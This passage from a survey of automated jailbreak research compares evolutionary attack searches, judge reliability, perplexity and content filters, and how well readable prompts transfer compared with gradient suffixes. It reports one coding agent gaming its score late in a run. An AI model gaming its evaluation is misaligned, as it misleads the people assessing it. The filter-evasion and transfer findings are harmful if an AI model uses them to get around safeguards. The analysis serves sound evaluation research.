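AutoRISE and RedEvoAgent each keep one candidate and accept only improvements, a method called hill climbing. AgenticRed has some competition within each generation, and GPT-5 can combine ideas from any programs in the archive. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to a full evolutionary algorithm. It converts 47 published jailbreak methods, including TAP, into programs with a common format. A coding agent based on Kimi K3 then revises one program, combines two or writes a new one.

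To choose parents for a combination, RedDarwin considers how well a program's offspring have done. It draws a random number for each program *i* from the distribution

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{c} R(c),\; 1 + \sum_{c} \big(1 - R(c)\big)\Big)$$

where the sums run over the program's offspring *c*, and *R*(*c*) is an offspring's average ASR on the development models. Programs with high draws become parents. Suppose a program has four offspring with ASRs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Its distribution is Beta(4.2, 1.8), with a mean of 0.70. A program without offspring has the distribution Beta(1, 1), in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so it still has a fair chance of selection. The rule can also favour a program that works poorly on its own but contributes a useful part to its descendants.

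The revised versions of the 47 methods averaged an ASR of 47.3% on the development requests and models, compared with 18.8% for the originals. Combinations beat the better of their two parents by an average of 10.7 points.

Selection only partly explains such gains, because a capable language model writes the mutations. Random edits would usually break the code, while GPT-5 or Kimi K3 can propose changes that run and draw on published research. When Yuan and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1, the search barely improved on its starting archive. When they removed the stronger of the two starting systems, progress stopped after the second generation. Writing one program per generation instead of three lowered the best result by only six points, and even this drop may be due to fewer attempts.

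The searches also relied heavily on known techniques. In AgenticRed's run against Llama 2, attack templates and genetic operators appeared in every generation, and the programs became more alike over time. In AutoRISE's frontier run, two techniques the agent added produced 97% of the successes. Other researchers had published at least one of them in 2024, and the agent's instructions included a list of techniques to consider. Choosing and adapting known methods still helps an attacker, but it is weaker evidence that program search discovers new kinds of attack.

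Ma and colleagues tried to separate the agent's ability from the value of its library. Two coding agents attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 requests, with at most ten queries per request. Kimi K3 succeeded on 5 requests without a library, 10 with the original 47 programs, and 15 when the evolved programs were added. Grok 4.6 succeeded on 6 without a library and 10 with the full one. The evolved programs seem to help, although the counts are small. They may suit Kimi K3 better than Grok 4.6 because Kimi K3 wrote them.

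These tests don't isolate the effect of selection. A direct comparison would give the same model the same number of attempts to write programs, without showing it the scores of earlier programs. This would correspond to Rainbow Teaming's baseline without stepping stones.

### Overfitting the test

A search over programs can overfit to its test more than a search over prompts, because it can change more. It may overfit to particular requests, particular target models or the judge. Averaging RedDarwin's per-model results helps separate the effect of new requests from that of new models. The eleven evolved programs and five originals are those that did best in development.

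| | Development requests and models | New requests, same models | New requests, new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs | 50.2% | 39.2% | 37.5% |
| Evolved programs | 91.8% | 85.0% | 64.6% |

Switching to new models lowered the evolved programs' ASR by 20 points and the original programs' by less than two. Some of what evolution added therefore worked only on the models used in development, since the new models were not much harder to attack in general. The evolved programs' ASR was still 27 points higher than the originals'.

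Individual programs can fail by more than the averages suggest. One evolved program succeeded on 96.5% of the development requests but on only 12% of the new requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another scored 78% in development and 84% on Gemini, the highest rate of any program in that test. An attacker who kept only the program with the highest development score would have discarded the one that worked best on Gemini.

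Validation requests reduce overfitting, but the search can overfit them too. In one of RedEvoAgent's runs, the fourth round raised the validation score from 18.5% to 28.1% and lowered the test score from 28.8% to 20.8%. The validation set had only 20 requests, so a few could account for the apparent improvement. Zhang and colleagues found that the new document relied more on two tools, which suited the validation requests better than the test requests.

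*JailbreakSkill* evolves new skills from requests that its initial library failed to break, then keeps the skills that help on those same requests. Its success rate after this stage is a fair measure of what share of those requests it eventually broke, but it doesn't measure how well the new skills would work on other requests.

An agent that can edit code may also raise its score without improving the attack. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent improving gradient-based attack code outperformed more than 30 existing methods. But it also reports that late in one run the agent began to game its score, and that those gains disappeared on held-out targets.

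Held-out requests and models don't protect against a biased judge if the same judge scores them. Yuan and colleagues therefore applied a second judge, StrongREJECT, which grades the quality of harmful replies. Its scores also rose over the generations, so the improvement wasn't only due to HarmBench's classifier. They then had five people assess 200 replies. Of the 151 that the classifier had counted as successes, a majority of the raters rejected 13, or about 9%. If the same share applied to GPT-5.1, its ASR would fall from 100% to about 91%.

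## How success is counted, and how far it depends on the judge

Rainbow Teaming reports an attack success rate of 92% on Llama 2, PAIR reports 48% on GPT-4, and AgenticRed reports 100% on GPT-5.1, but these rates don't all have the same denominator. Rainbow Teaming divides by the number of prompts in its final archive, while PAIR and AgenticRed divide by the number of requested behaviours and count a behaviour as a success if any attempt to elicit it worked.

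A formula in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* shows how much the number of attempts matters. Suppose an attacker has made *m* attempts at one request and the judge accepted *k* of them. Someone who made only *n* of those attempts, chosen at random, could expect a success rate of

$$1 - \binom{m-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{m}{n}$$

The fraction is the chance that all *n* attempts are drawn from the failures. If the judge accepted 2 of 100 attempts, the expected success rate is 2% for one attempt, 19% for ten, 75% for fifty and 100% for all hundred. These rates differ only in the number of attempts, with the same target and prompts.

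### Any unsafe reply, or the one requested

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested Rainbow Teaming on fixed requests. They produced 1,000 prompts, ten for each of the 100 misuse behaviours in JailbreakBench, and counted a prompt as successful if a classifier marked any of four replies to it as harmful. They ran PAIR with the same attacker model for comparison, and applied two classifiers to the results.

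| | JailbreakBench's classifier | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, successful prompts | 8 of 1,000 | 66 of 1,000 |
| Rainbow Teaming, behaviours broken | 7 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| PAIR, successful prompts | 1 of 2,000 | 14 of 2,000 |
| PAIR, behaviours broken | 1 of 100 | 11 of 100 |

Rainbow Teaming's success rate in this experiment is 0.8%, 6.6%, 7% or 41%, depending on the classifier and the denominator. All four rates are far below the 90% or more that it reached on its own archives. Rainbow Teaming did better than PAIR under both classifiers, so the choice of judge here changed the rates much more than the ranking of the methods.

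These rates differ from the archive results partly because the criteria for success differ. In the main tests, GPT-4 judged only whether a reply was unsafe in some way. Llama Guard applied a stricter criterion, under which the reply had to violate the specific risk category the prompt was labelled with. JailbreakBench requires a particular piece of harmful content.

Suppose a chatbot is trained never to discuss fruit, and a user asks it how to prune a lemon tree. The chatbot replies that lemons taste best in winter. This reply would pass a test for any mention of fruit, or even of citrus fruit, but it would fail a stricter test that requires pruning instructions. A search that counts any mention of fruit can fill an archive with such replies. That looser test suits a developer who wants the model to avoid the subject entirely, but estimating what an attacker could obtain requires the stricter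 one.

Papers also differ in what the judge reads. PAIR's judge sees the rewritten prompt as context, while Rainbow Teaming's sees only the replies. Xu and colleagues argue for giving the judge the original request, but in their formula for attack success rate, the judge receives the rewritten prompt.

### Six judges, one hundred replies

Before choosing a judge for PAIR, Chao and colleagues tested six candidates on 100 prompt-reply pairs for AdvBench behaviours. Three experts labelled each pair, with 95% agreement, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 43 jailbreaks and 57 failed attacks. The last column uses these totals to calculate how many jailbreaks each judge would have reported.

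| Judge | Agreement with people | Failed attacks accepted | Jailbreaks missed | Jailbreaks reported (correct: 43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% | 49 |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% | 36 |
| GCG's list of refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% | 49 |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% | 27 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% | 25 |
| BERT, a small fine-tuned model | 66% | 4% | 74% | 13 |

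Depending on the judge, the same 100 replies would give an attack success rate (ASR) anywhere from 13% to 49%. GPT-4 and the phrase list would both give 49%, but GPT-4 misjudged 12 replies and the phrase list misjudged 20. The phrase list accepted 13 failed attacks and missed 7 jailbreaks. Because these two kinds of error partly cancel in the total, a judge can produce a nearly correct success rate while misjudging many individual replies.

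Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as their judge for its low false-positive rate. Its rate was 7%, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's and higher than BERT's 4%, though they describe it as the lowest of the six judges. BERT and GPT-4 Turbo both missed more jailbreaks than Llama Guard did.

In Rainbow Teaming's JailbreakBench test, Llama Guard counted 66 of 1,000 prompts as successful. With the same 7% false-positive rate, it would have counted about 70 even if every attack had failed. But the test used different replies and different instructions for Llama Guard, so this calculation doesn't show that the 66 successes were errors, and only human labels could establish whether they were.

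### One attack, two papers

PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 is 48% in its own paper and 60% in Mehrotra and colleagues' paper on TAP. They suggest that chance and model updates could explain such differences. The published experiments also differ in almost every other respect.

| | PAIR's paper (48%) | TAP's paper (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 from JailbreakBench | 50 from AdvBench |
| Judge | Llama Guard | GPT-4 |
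| Attacker model | Mixtral | Vicuna-13B |
| Target | GPT-4 Turbo preview, January 2024 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
| Most queries per request | 90 | Apparently 60 |

GPT-4 counts more replies as successful than Llama Guard does, which should raise the success rate in TAP's paper, but the smaller budget and weaker attacker model should lower it.

In TAP's paper, GPT-4 Turbo's apparent improvement in safety over GPT-4 came almost entirely from the judge. By the judge's count, PAIR succeeded on 60% of the requests to GPT-4 but only 44% of those to GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, which is a closer match to the target in PAIR's paper. When Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the replies by hand, the rates were 60% and 58%, or 30 and 29 of the 50 requests.

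As a judge, GPT-4 missed at least seven jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo, which is hard to reconcile with the 0% false-negative rate the paper reports for it. These misses also show that automatic judges can underestimate an attack's success as well as overestimate it.

### Why search makes judge errors worse

An error rate measured on single replies can be misleading once a program makes many attempts and stops at the first accepted reply. Suppose a target never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly accepts 7% of its replies. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success in PAIR's 90 tries would be

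$$1 - 0.93^{90} \approx 0.9985$$

PAIR would then appear to break a perfectly safe model on nearly every request.

PAIR's own results contradict this prediction. With the same judge and budget, PAIR recorded no successes against Claude 2.1 on 100 requests. The judge scored up to 9,000 replies in that test, so a 7% error rate would have produced up to about 630 false successes.

The assumption of independence fails because judges make more mistakes on some kinds of reply than on others. Suppose a judge wrongly counts one flat refusal in 10,000 as a success, but one evasive half-answer in five. If 35% of the failed attacks in a test set ended in half-answers, the measured false-positive rate would be 7%. Yet 90 tries against a target that always refuses flatly would produce a false success less than 1% of the time, while 12 half-answers from another target would alone produce at least one 93%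 of the time. Near-identical replies also tend to get the same verdict, so 90 similar refusals give the judge far fewer than 90 independent chances to make a mistake.

A model's measured resistance may depend partly on how it refuses, because a refusal that first discusses the topic in general terms gives the judge more chances to make an error than a single-sentence refusal does.

Missed jailbreaks matter less as the number of tries grows. If a search produces three real jailbreaks and Llama Guard misses each one 47% of the time, it will miss all three only about 10% of the time, assuming independent errors. This is why PAIR could score 88% on Vicuna with a judge that recognized only 53% of jailbreaks in the earlier test. In a long search, a low false-positive rate matters more than high agreement with people on single replies.

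Searches that rank candidates by a graded score tend to select replies that the judge has overrated. Suppose a judge rates replies from 1 to 10 with errors that have a standard deviation of one point, and a search produces 90 replies that all deserve a 5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest rating will average about 7.5, even though the reply that receives it is no better than the others. An evolutionary search then uses the prompt behind that reply as a parent, so whatever misled the judge can spread through the population.

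TAP selects prompts by a judge's score and PAIR doesn't, so TAP may favor prompts that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Their results fit this explanation. Averaged over the nine targets in TAP's paper, replacing the judge's labels with human ones lowered TAP's success rate from 78% to 66%, and PAIR's only from 58% to 53%. TAP's lead shrank from 20 percentage points to 13. Rainbow Teaming had the same problem when Llama Guard's score guided its search.

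False positives from the judge that guides a search lower the measured success rate if a more accurate judge makes the final count. Mehrotra and colleagues replaced the GPT-4 evaluator inside TAP with GPT-3.5 but still used GPT-4 for the final count. TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. GPT-3.5 often misclassified failures as jailbreaks, so the search stopped after an average of 4.4 queries, usually without finding a real jailbreak. If GPT-3.5 had also made the final count, those early stops would have looked like quick successes.

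### Empty jailbreaks

A judge can also count a reply as a success because it sounds cooperative, even if it contains nothing useful. For example, a chatbot that agrees to explain how to bake bread but only describes the smell of bakeries hasn't refused, but it hasn't given any instructions either.

In their 2024 paper on the StrongREJECT benchmark, Souly and colleagues found that the usual evaluation methods of the time rated jailbreaks as much more effective than people did. This was partly because prompts that got past a model's safety training also tended to make it less capable, so it complied but answered badly. They called these cases empty jailbreaks. StrongREJECT's judge therefore grades how much useful information a reply gives, as well as whether it refuses.

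The problem persists with newer models. Limbach and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of automatic judges with human annotators by Schwinn and colleagues, which again found many false positives, commonly for attacks that only just got past a refusal. Requiring a higher score to count a success reduced the error, so Limbach and colleagues set their threshold at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In their human study, Limbach and colleagues found that automatic judges overestimated the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 213%. With that worst-case error, a judge would count about 63 of 100 replies as harmful when only 20 were, which could make a weak attack look strong.

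Their attack was at particular risk because they trained its attacker model on scores from StrongREJECT's judge. They therefore checked the results with HarmBench's classifier and human raters. When people judged the replies, the attack still had a considerable lead over the strongest alternative. As with TAP and PAIR, changing the judge affected the ranking of the methods less than their success rates. Comparisons under a single judge are thus more trustworthy than absolute rates, although the PAIR results on GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo show that these comparisons can also mislead.

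### Thirteen attacks and several measures

More than 70% of the 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed measured attacks only by their success rate. Their Security Cube framework, published in May 2026, also measures consistency, concentration, cost and other properties. They applied it to 13 attacks and five defences, mostly with requests from HarmBench. The ten main target models date from 2023 to 2025.

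They also compared automatic judges with human annotators. For each judge, they report how much its attack success rate (ASR) differs from the human ASR, along with an F1 score. The F1 score combines the share of accepted replies that are real jailbreaks with the share of real jailbreaks that the judge accepts, and is 1 for a perfect judge. The most accurate judge was a multi-agent system, in which several language model calls assess different aspects of a reply. Its ASR differed from the human ASR by 0.34 percentage points, and its F1 score was 0.99.

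Llama Guard's estimate of the attack success rate (ASR) was off by 8.33 points, with an F1 score of 0.90, but it ran 47 times faster and used one-eighteenth of the tokens. A single model asked for a yes-or-no verdict was off by 11.66 points. Where language model judges disagreed with people, the judges had often relied on superficial cues, such as an agreeable opening, or misclassified harmful content inside a fictional story. Jailbreak searches often produce both features, so judges are likely to be least reliable on the replies that are most important to score correctly.

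An F1 score of 0.90 is much higher than the score of about 0.66 that the figures above imply for Llama Guard in PAIR's test. The two tests used different replies, and may also have used different versions of Llama Guard and different instructions. A judge's accuracy on one set of replies is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another, so a team that relies on an automatic judge needs human labels for a sample of its own results.

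The concentration index shows how unevenly an attack's success is spread over the target models. If $\alpha_i$ is the ASR on model *i*, the index is

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\right)^2$$

An index of how unevenly an attack's success is spread across ten models ranges from 0.10, when the attack works equally well on all of them, to 1, when it works on only one. LLM-Adaptive had an average attack success rate of about 58% and an index of 0.16. It succeeded on more than 90% of requests to six of the models and on 5% or less for the other four, so the average is far from its rate on any one model. CodeAttacker had a similar average of about 55%, but its rates ranged from 28% to 80%, and its index was 0.11. The index doesn't measure the level of success, so an attack that worked on 1% of requests to every model would also score 0.10.

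To measure consistency, Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts with each attack for each of 12 questions. They define stability as the standard deviation of success rates across different requests, so a lower value means a more consistent attack. Most of the published values instead match the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results for one question, where one success in ten gives 0.30 and five give 0.50. An attack that always fails scores 0, the same as one that always works, so stability can be interpreted only alongside the success rate.

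PAIR's average of 0.31 was the second highest among the 13 attacks. On several questions, some of its ten prompts succeeded and others failed, so a single run doesn't reliably show how well it works on a particular request.

Counting tokens also changes how the attacks compare. On Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, PAIR used about 74,000 tokens per request and succeeded on 37% of them. CodeAttacker, which fills in a fixed template and doesn't learn from the target's replies, used about 900 tokens per request and succeeded on 57.5%.

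## Do readable attacks evade filters and transfer better than suffixes?

AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP and Rainbow Teaming all write readable prompts, while GCG's suffixes are gibberish. Advocates of readable attacks claim that filters are less likely to block them and that they are more likely to work on new models. There is good evidence that readable attacks are better at evading filters that measure perplexity. Better transfer is harder to establish, because the published comparisons change several things besides readability.

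### What a perplexity filter catches

Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 and based their filter's threshold on the requests in AdvBench. Their GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged a perplexity of about 1,028, compared with 54 for AutoDAN and 23 for the handwritten jailbreak that AutoDAN starts from. Chao and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity among the 100 misuse behaviours in JailbreakBench. The table shows success rates without and with each filter, on models from 2023 and early 2024.

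| Readable attack and target | GCG | Readable attack |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 7B | 45.4% → 0% | 60.8% → 60.8% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna 7B | 97.1% → 39.2% | 97.7% → 97.7% |
| AutoDAN, Guanaco 7B | 98.1% → 40.6% | 98.5% → 98.5% |
| PAIR, Vicuna 13B | 56% → 3% | 88% → 81% |
| PAIR, Llama 2 7B | 2% → 0% | 4% → 3% |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 57% → 1% | 51% → 17% |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 4% → 0% | 48% → 40% |

In the AutoDAN paper's test, perplexity detection completely undermined GCG only on Llama 2, although the paper's introduction makes the claim without that limit. On Vicuna and Guanaco, about 40% of GCG's successful attacks passed the filter, even though its prompts for Vicuna had a higher average perplexity (1,532) than those for Llama 2. A few extremely improbable suffixes can raise an average a lot while many others stay below the threshold.

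The filter in the PAIR paper blocked nearly all of GCG's successful attacks on Vicuna. The models and judges differed, but the threshold may matter more. A threshold set at the highest perplexity among 100 requests depends entirely on a single request, so a different list could make the filter stricter or looser.

Readable attacks don't always get past perplexity filters. Filtering stopped two thirds of PAIR's successful attacks on GPT-3.5 but only a sixth of those on GPT-4. The threshold was the same, so the prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 must have been less ordinary text. The reason is unclear, but a language model can evidently write prompts with unusually high perplexity.

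A perplexity filter detects strange text, whatever the prompt asks for. Both teams derived their thresholds from harmful requests, and Chao and colleagues' threshold guarantees that every undisguised request in their list passes. The model's safety training still has to refuse harmful requests written in plain English.

The length of a prompt also affects the result, because perplexity is an average over tokens. If a 15-token request has a perplexity of 50 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 100,000, the two together have a perplexity of about 3,800. The same suffix added to 400 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 30 would give only 44. GCG's suffix makes up much of a short prompt, while AutoDAN's prompts are long, so this kind of filter flags GCG more easily partly because of length, not just readability. A defender can avoid this problem by calculating perplexity over short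 stretches of text.

The table covers only attacks, but the filter also blocks harmless prompts, about one in ten by Jain and colleagues' figure. At that rate, if one prompt in 10,000 were a suffix attack, the filter would block about 1,000 harmless prompts for each attack it caught. A higher threshold would block fewer harmless prompts but let more suffixes through. Because GPT-2 was trained mainly on English text, a filter based on it would probably also block harmless prompts more often when they are written in other languages.

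Chao and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and bases its response on the answers to all of them. They used ten copies and changed 10% of the characters. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 56% to 5%, since a suffix tuned token by token seldom works after such changes. PAIR's fell from 88% to 39% on Vicuna and from 48% to 25% on GPT-4. Readable prompts were more robust to random changes than suffixes, but their success rate still fell by about half. In both this test and the filter test, PAIR searched against undefended models, so its prompts were not adapted to either defence.

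### Filters that judge content

A filter can also use a classifier that judges whether text is harmful. Xu and colleagues placed one such classifier, Llama Guard, in front of two open models, Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024), and measured what share of each attack's successes it removed.

| Attack | Removed on Mistral | Removed on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 25% | 0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 31% | 0% |
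| GPTFuzzer | 98% | 96% |
| Best-of-N (random surface edits) | 98% | 100% |

GPTFuzzer's templates are also readable, yet Llama Guard stopped nearly all of them, probably because GPTFuzzer inserts the harmful question unchanged and the classifier can still detect it. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo instead rewrite the request. Evading this kind of filter seems to depend on how well an attack disguises its purpose, and readable text helps only because it makes such disguise possible.

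Hidden State Guard, a classifier that uses a model's internal states instead of the text, blocked at least 96% of successful PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo attacks on both Mistral and Llama 3. Against ActorBreaker, a readable attack that spreads its request over several turns, it blocked only 32% of successful attacks on Mistral and 46% on Llama 3.

An output filter checks the model's answer as well as the prompt. Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP against models whose replies had to pass Llama Guard. On GPT-4, TAP's success rate fell only from 90% to 84%. On GPT-4o it stayed about the same (94% without the filter and 96% with it), but the average number of queries rose from 16 to 50. On PaLM-2 and Claude 3 Opus, the success rate fell by 20 and 16 percentage points.

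### How often attacks transfer

The next table compares readable attacks with GCG when both searches ran on the same model, called the source model. All the models date from 2023 or early 2024.

| Readable attack | Judge | Source → target | Readable | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (2023) | List of refusal phrases | Vicuna → Guanaco | 70.6% | 11.9% |
| | | Vicuna → Llama 2 | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| | | Llama 2 → Vicuna | 72.9% | 13.7% |
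| | | Llama 2 → GPT-3.5 | 65.8% | 16.5% |
| PAIR (2023–24) | Llama Guard | Vicuna → GPT-4 | 27% | 4% |
| | | Vicuna → GPT-3.5 | 52% | 57% |
| | | Vicuna → Gemini-Pro | 25% | 4% |
| | | Vicuna → Llama 2 | 1% | 0% |
| | | Vicuna → Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% |

The readable attack usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin. But AutoDAN succeeded less often on Llama 2 than GCG did on Vicuna and Guanaco, so the target can matter more than the attack.

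The AutoDAN paper calculates transfer rates over all 520 requests, including those on which the search failed. The PAIR paper counts only prompts that had worked on the source model, so its rates don't reflect how many such prompts each method found. GCG's suffixes were slightly more likely to transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5, but PAIR had succeeded on 88 requests on Vicuna and GCG on only 56. At the rates in the table, about 46 of PAIR's prompts would work on GPT-3.5, compared with about 32 of GCG's.

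The TAP paper includes a larger comparison on AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. It reports how many prompts worked on the source model and then on each new model.

| Attack and source | Prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | PaLM-2 | Gemini-Pro | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, GPT-4 Turbo | 42 | 20 | 34 | 10 | 31 | 6 | 0 |
| TAP, Vicuna | 49 | 11 | 20 | 12 | 27 | 4 | 0 |
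| PAIR, GPT-4 Turbo | 22 | 12 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 47 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| GCG, Vicuna | 50 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For prompts built on Vicuna, the average transfer rate over these six targets was 25% for TAP, 15% for PAIR and 5% for GCG. This supports the claim that readable attacks transfer better, although GCG matched PAIR on PaLM-2. GCG's transfer rate to GPT-3.5 was only 8% in these tests, compared with 57% in the PAIR paper. The two teams used different GPT-3.5 versions, requests and judges, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how well suffixes generally transfer to GPT-3.5.

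Rainbow Teaming's transfer test shows how widely transfer can vary among prompts from a single readable method, though it didn't include GCG. Samvelyan and colleagues evolved archives of prompts against each of four open models, then tried them on the other models and on GPT-4o. A prompt succeeded if Llama Guard marked any of four replies as harmful.

| Source | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
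|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% (source) | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% (source) | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% (source) | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% (source) | 41% |

On average, a prompt was about half as likely to succeed on a new model as on its source model. Rates ranged from 1% (Mistral to Llama 2) to 93% (Vicuna to Mistral), so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair.

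### Do readable attacks transfer because of their meaning?

The usual explanation is that different models process English in similar ways, so an argument or fictional setting that works on one may work on another. A gradient, by contrast, comes from one model's weights, so following it may fit a suffix to that model's peculiarities. Liu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and cite as evidence the original GCG paper's observation that suffixes built on several models at once transferred better and seemed more meaningful.

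Part of this is plausible, since GCG's transfer declined late in a run, as overfitting would predict. But overfitting doesn't require gradients. The genetic AutoDAN uses the same loss as GCG and also optimizes against one model, but it differs from GCG in starting text, edits and prompt length as well as readability. The other AutoDAN, by Zhu and colleagues, shows that gradients can also produce readable text. Comparing GCG with the genetic AutoDAN therefore can't separate the effect of readable text from the effect of avoiding gradients.

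The comparison also used the form of GCG least likely to transfer, which optimizes a separate suffix for each request on a single model. The suffixes that did well on commercial models in 2023 were optimized across many requests and several source models. The work on the refusal direction suggests that unreadable strings can also exploit something that models share, so they may transfer even if they mean nothing to a human reader.

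Mehrotra and colleagues suggest another reason for GCG's poor results: developers may have protected their models against it. This doesn't fit well with the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions they tested, which date from June 2023, the month before GCG was published. Any protection for those versions would have to have been added later, perhaps as filters around the model.

#### Weak receiving models

A high transfer rate may mean only that the new model is easy to jailbreak. In Rainbow Teaming's results, prompts developed against the other open models succeeded in 80% of attempts on Mistral and 69% on Vicuna, but 28% on Llama 3 and 13% on Llama 2. AutoDAN's prompts developed against Llama 2 worked slightly more often on GPT-3.5 (65.8%) than on Llama 2 (60.8%).

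Measuring what a transferred prompt adds requires knowing how often the new model complies without it. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) included plain HarmBench requests as a baseline. Five small DeepSeek models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, complied with 34 to 42% of them. Transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 33 to 39%, less than the plain requests on every one of the five, so the suffixes did not increase compliance.

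PAIR also did worse than the baseline on all five. Transferred TAP prompts did better, by 3 to 13 percentage points. They succeeded on 58% of requests to the 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, which complied with only 10% of plain requests. Some of the paper's figures could be copying errors. PAIR and transferred GCG have identical rates on each of the two GPT-4 versions, and the separate results for white-box TAP match those for transferred GCG on all five DeepSeek models.

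The baseline also makes GCG's 57% success rate on GPT-3.5 in the PAIR paper less impressive. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the same version of GPT-3.5 complied with 34% of plain requests. They used different requests and a different judge, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the suffixes may have caused less than half of their apparent successes.

AutoDAN's paper provides a partial baseline by testing the handwritten jailbreak that the search starts from. Without any search, this jailbreak succeeded on 36% of requests to Guanaco, about half the rate of the prompts that AutoDAN evolved on Vicuna. Much of AutoDAN's transfer to Guanaco may therefore come from the human idea behind the original jailbreak. On GPT-3.5, the handwritten jailbreak succeeded on only 0.4% of requests, compared with 65.8% for the evolved prompts. OpenAI may have trained GPT-3.5 against this well-known jailbreak,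 and new wording may have been enough to make it work again.

#### Shared training data

Models may also share weaknesses because they learned from similar text. Chao and colleagues combine this idea with the argument from meaning, and suggest that readable prompts exploit these shared weaknesses. Similar training data could also help suffixes transfer. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which may explain why, in the PAIR paper, GCG suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 but rarely on the other commercial models.

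Rainbow Teaming's results contain a similar hint. Vicuna and Mistral were both easy to attack, but prompts found by attacking Vicuna worked on GPT-4o 41% of the time, compared with 12% for Mistral's. Vicuna is built from a version of Llama 2, yet its prompts worked only 3% of the time on Meta's safety-trained Llama 2, so sharing weights does little to help prompts transfer if the later safety training differs enough.

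#### The strength of the source model

Samvelyan and colleagues found that prompts transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than the other way around. A search against a less safe model can stop at a thinly disguised request that a safer model may refuse. A search against a safer model filters out such requests, so the prompts that survive tend to be better disguised. They tested prompts from all four source models on GPT-4o, and those from Llama 3 did best, with a 66% success rate.

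TAP's prompts also transferred better from the stronger source, but similarity between models from one developer explains this at least as well as the source's strength does. The 42 prompts from GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 101 times on the six new models, while the 49 from Vicuna succeeded 74 times. Nearly all of the difference comes from the other OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, where the prompts from GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 54 of 84 attempts (64%) and those from Vicuna in 31 of 98 (32%). On the four models from other companies, the counts were 47 of 168 (28%) and 43 of 196 (22%).

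PAIR's transfer rates look higher from GPT-4 Turbo than from Vicuna partly because each rate covers only the requests that succeeded on the source model. On GPT-4 Turbo, PAIR succeeded on only 22 of 50 requests, probably the easier ones, which are also more likely to succeed on other models. On Vicuna it succeeded on 47, so that set includes many harder requests.

In these experiments on models from 2023 and 2024, readable prompts usually transferred better than suffixes optimized on a single model, but the choice of source and target models affected the transfer rate at least as much. Readable prompts may transfer better partly because their meaning is shared across models, although none of the experiments isolates that effect.

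### Transfer and cost in the 2026 comparison

Xu and colleagues provide the broadest recent data. They built prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B) and tested them on three others (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B), all from 2024 or 2025. They separately measured the average tokens and time per request on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Average transfer rate | Tokens | Seconds |
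|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 43.4% | 444,005 | 668 |
| PAP | 35.8% | 13,790 | 48 |
| ReNeLLM | 32.3% | 5,682 | 48 |
| ActorBreaker | 30.6% | 81,789 | 336 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.0% | 57,205 | 428 |
| PAIR | 28.4% | 74,162 | 112 |
| CodeAttacker | 18.0% | 889 | 15 |
| GPTFuzzer | 7.8% | 15,959 | 121 |
| Best-of-N | 4.1% | 28,781 | 127 |

This test did not include GCG, so it does not directly update the comparison between suffixes and readable prompts. Its results still count against readability as a general explanation for transfer. LLM-Adaptive, which combines a written template with a string of tokens found by search, transferred best, while GPTFuzzer's fully readable templates transferred to new models less than 8% of the time.

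Xu and colleagues attribute LLM-Adaptive's result to language models' tendency to continue a reply in the direction its opening suggests. PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, and ReNeLLM, which hides them inside another task, instead give the model something apparently harmless to do. These explanations fit the ranking, but the team didn't test them by removing the relevant features from the attacks.

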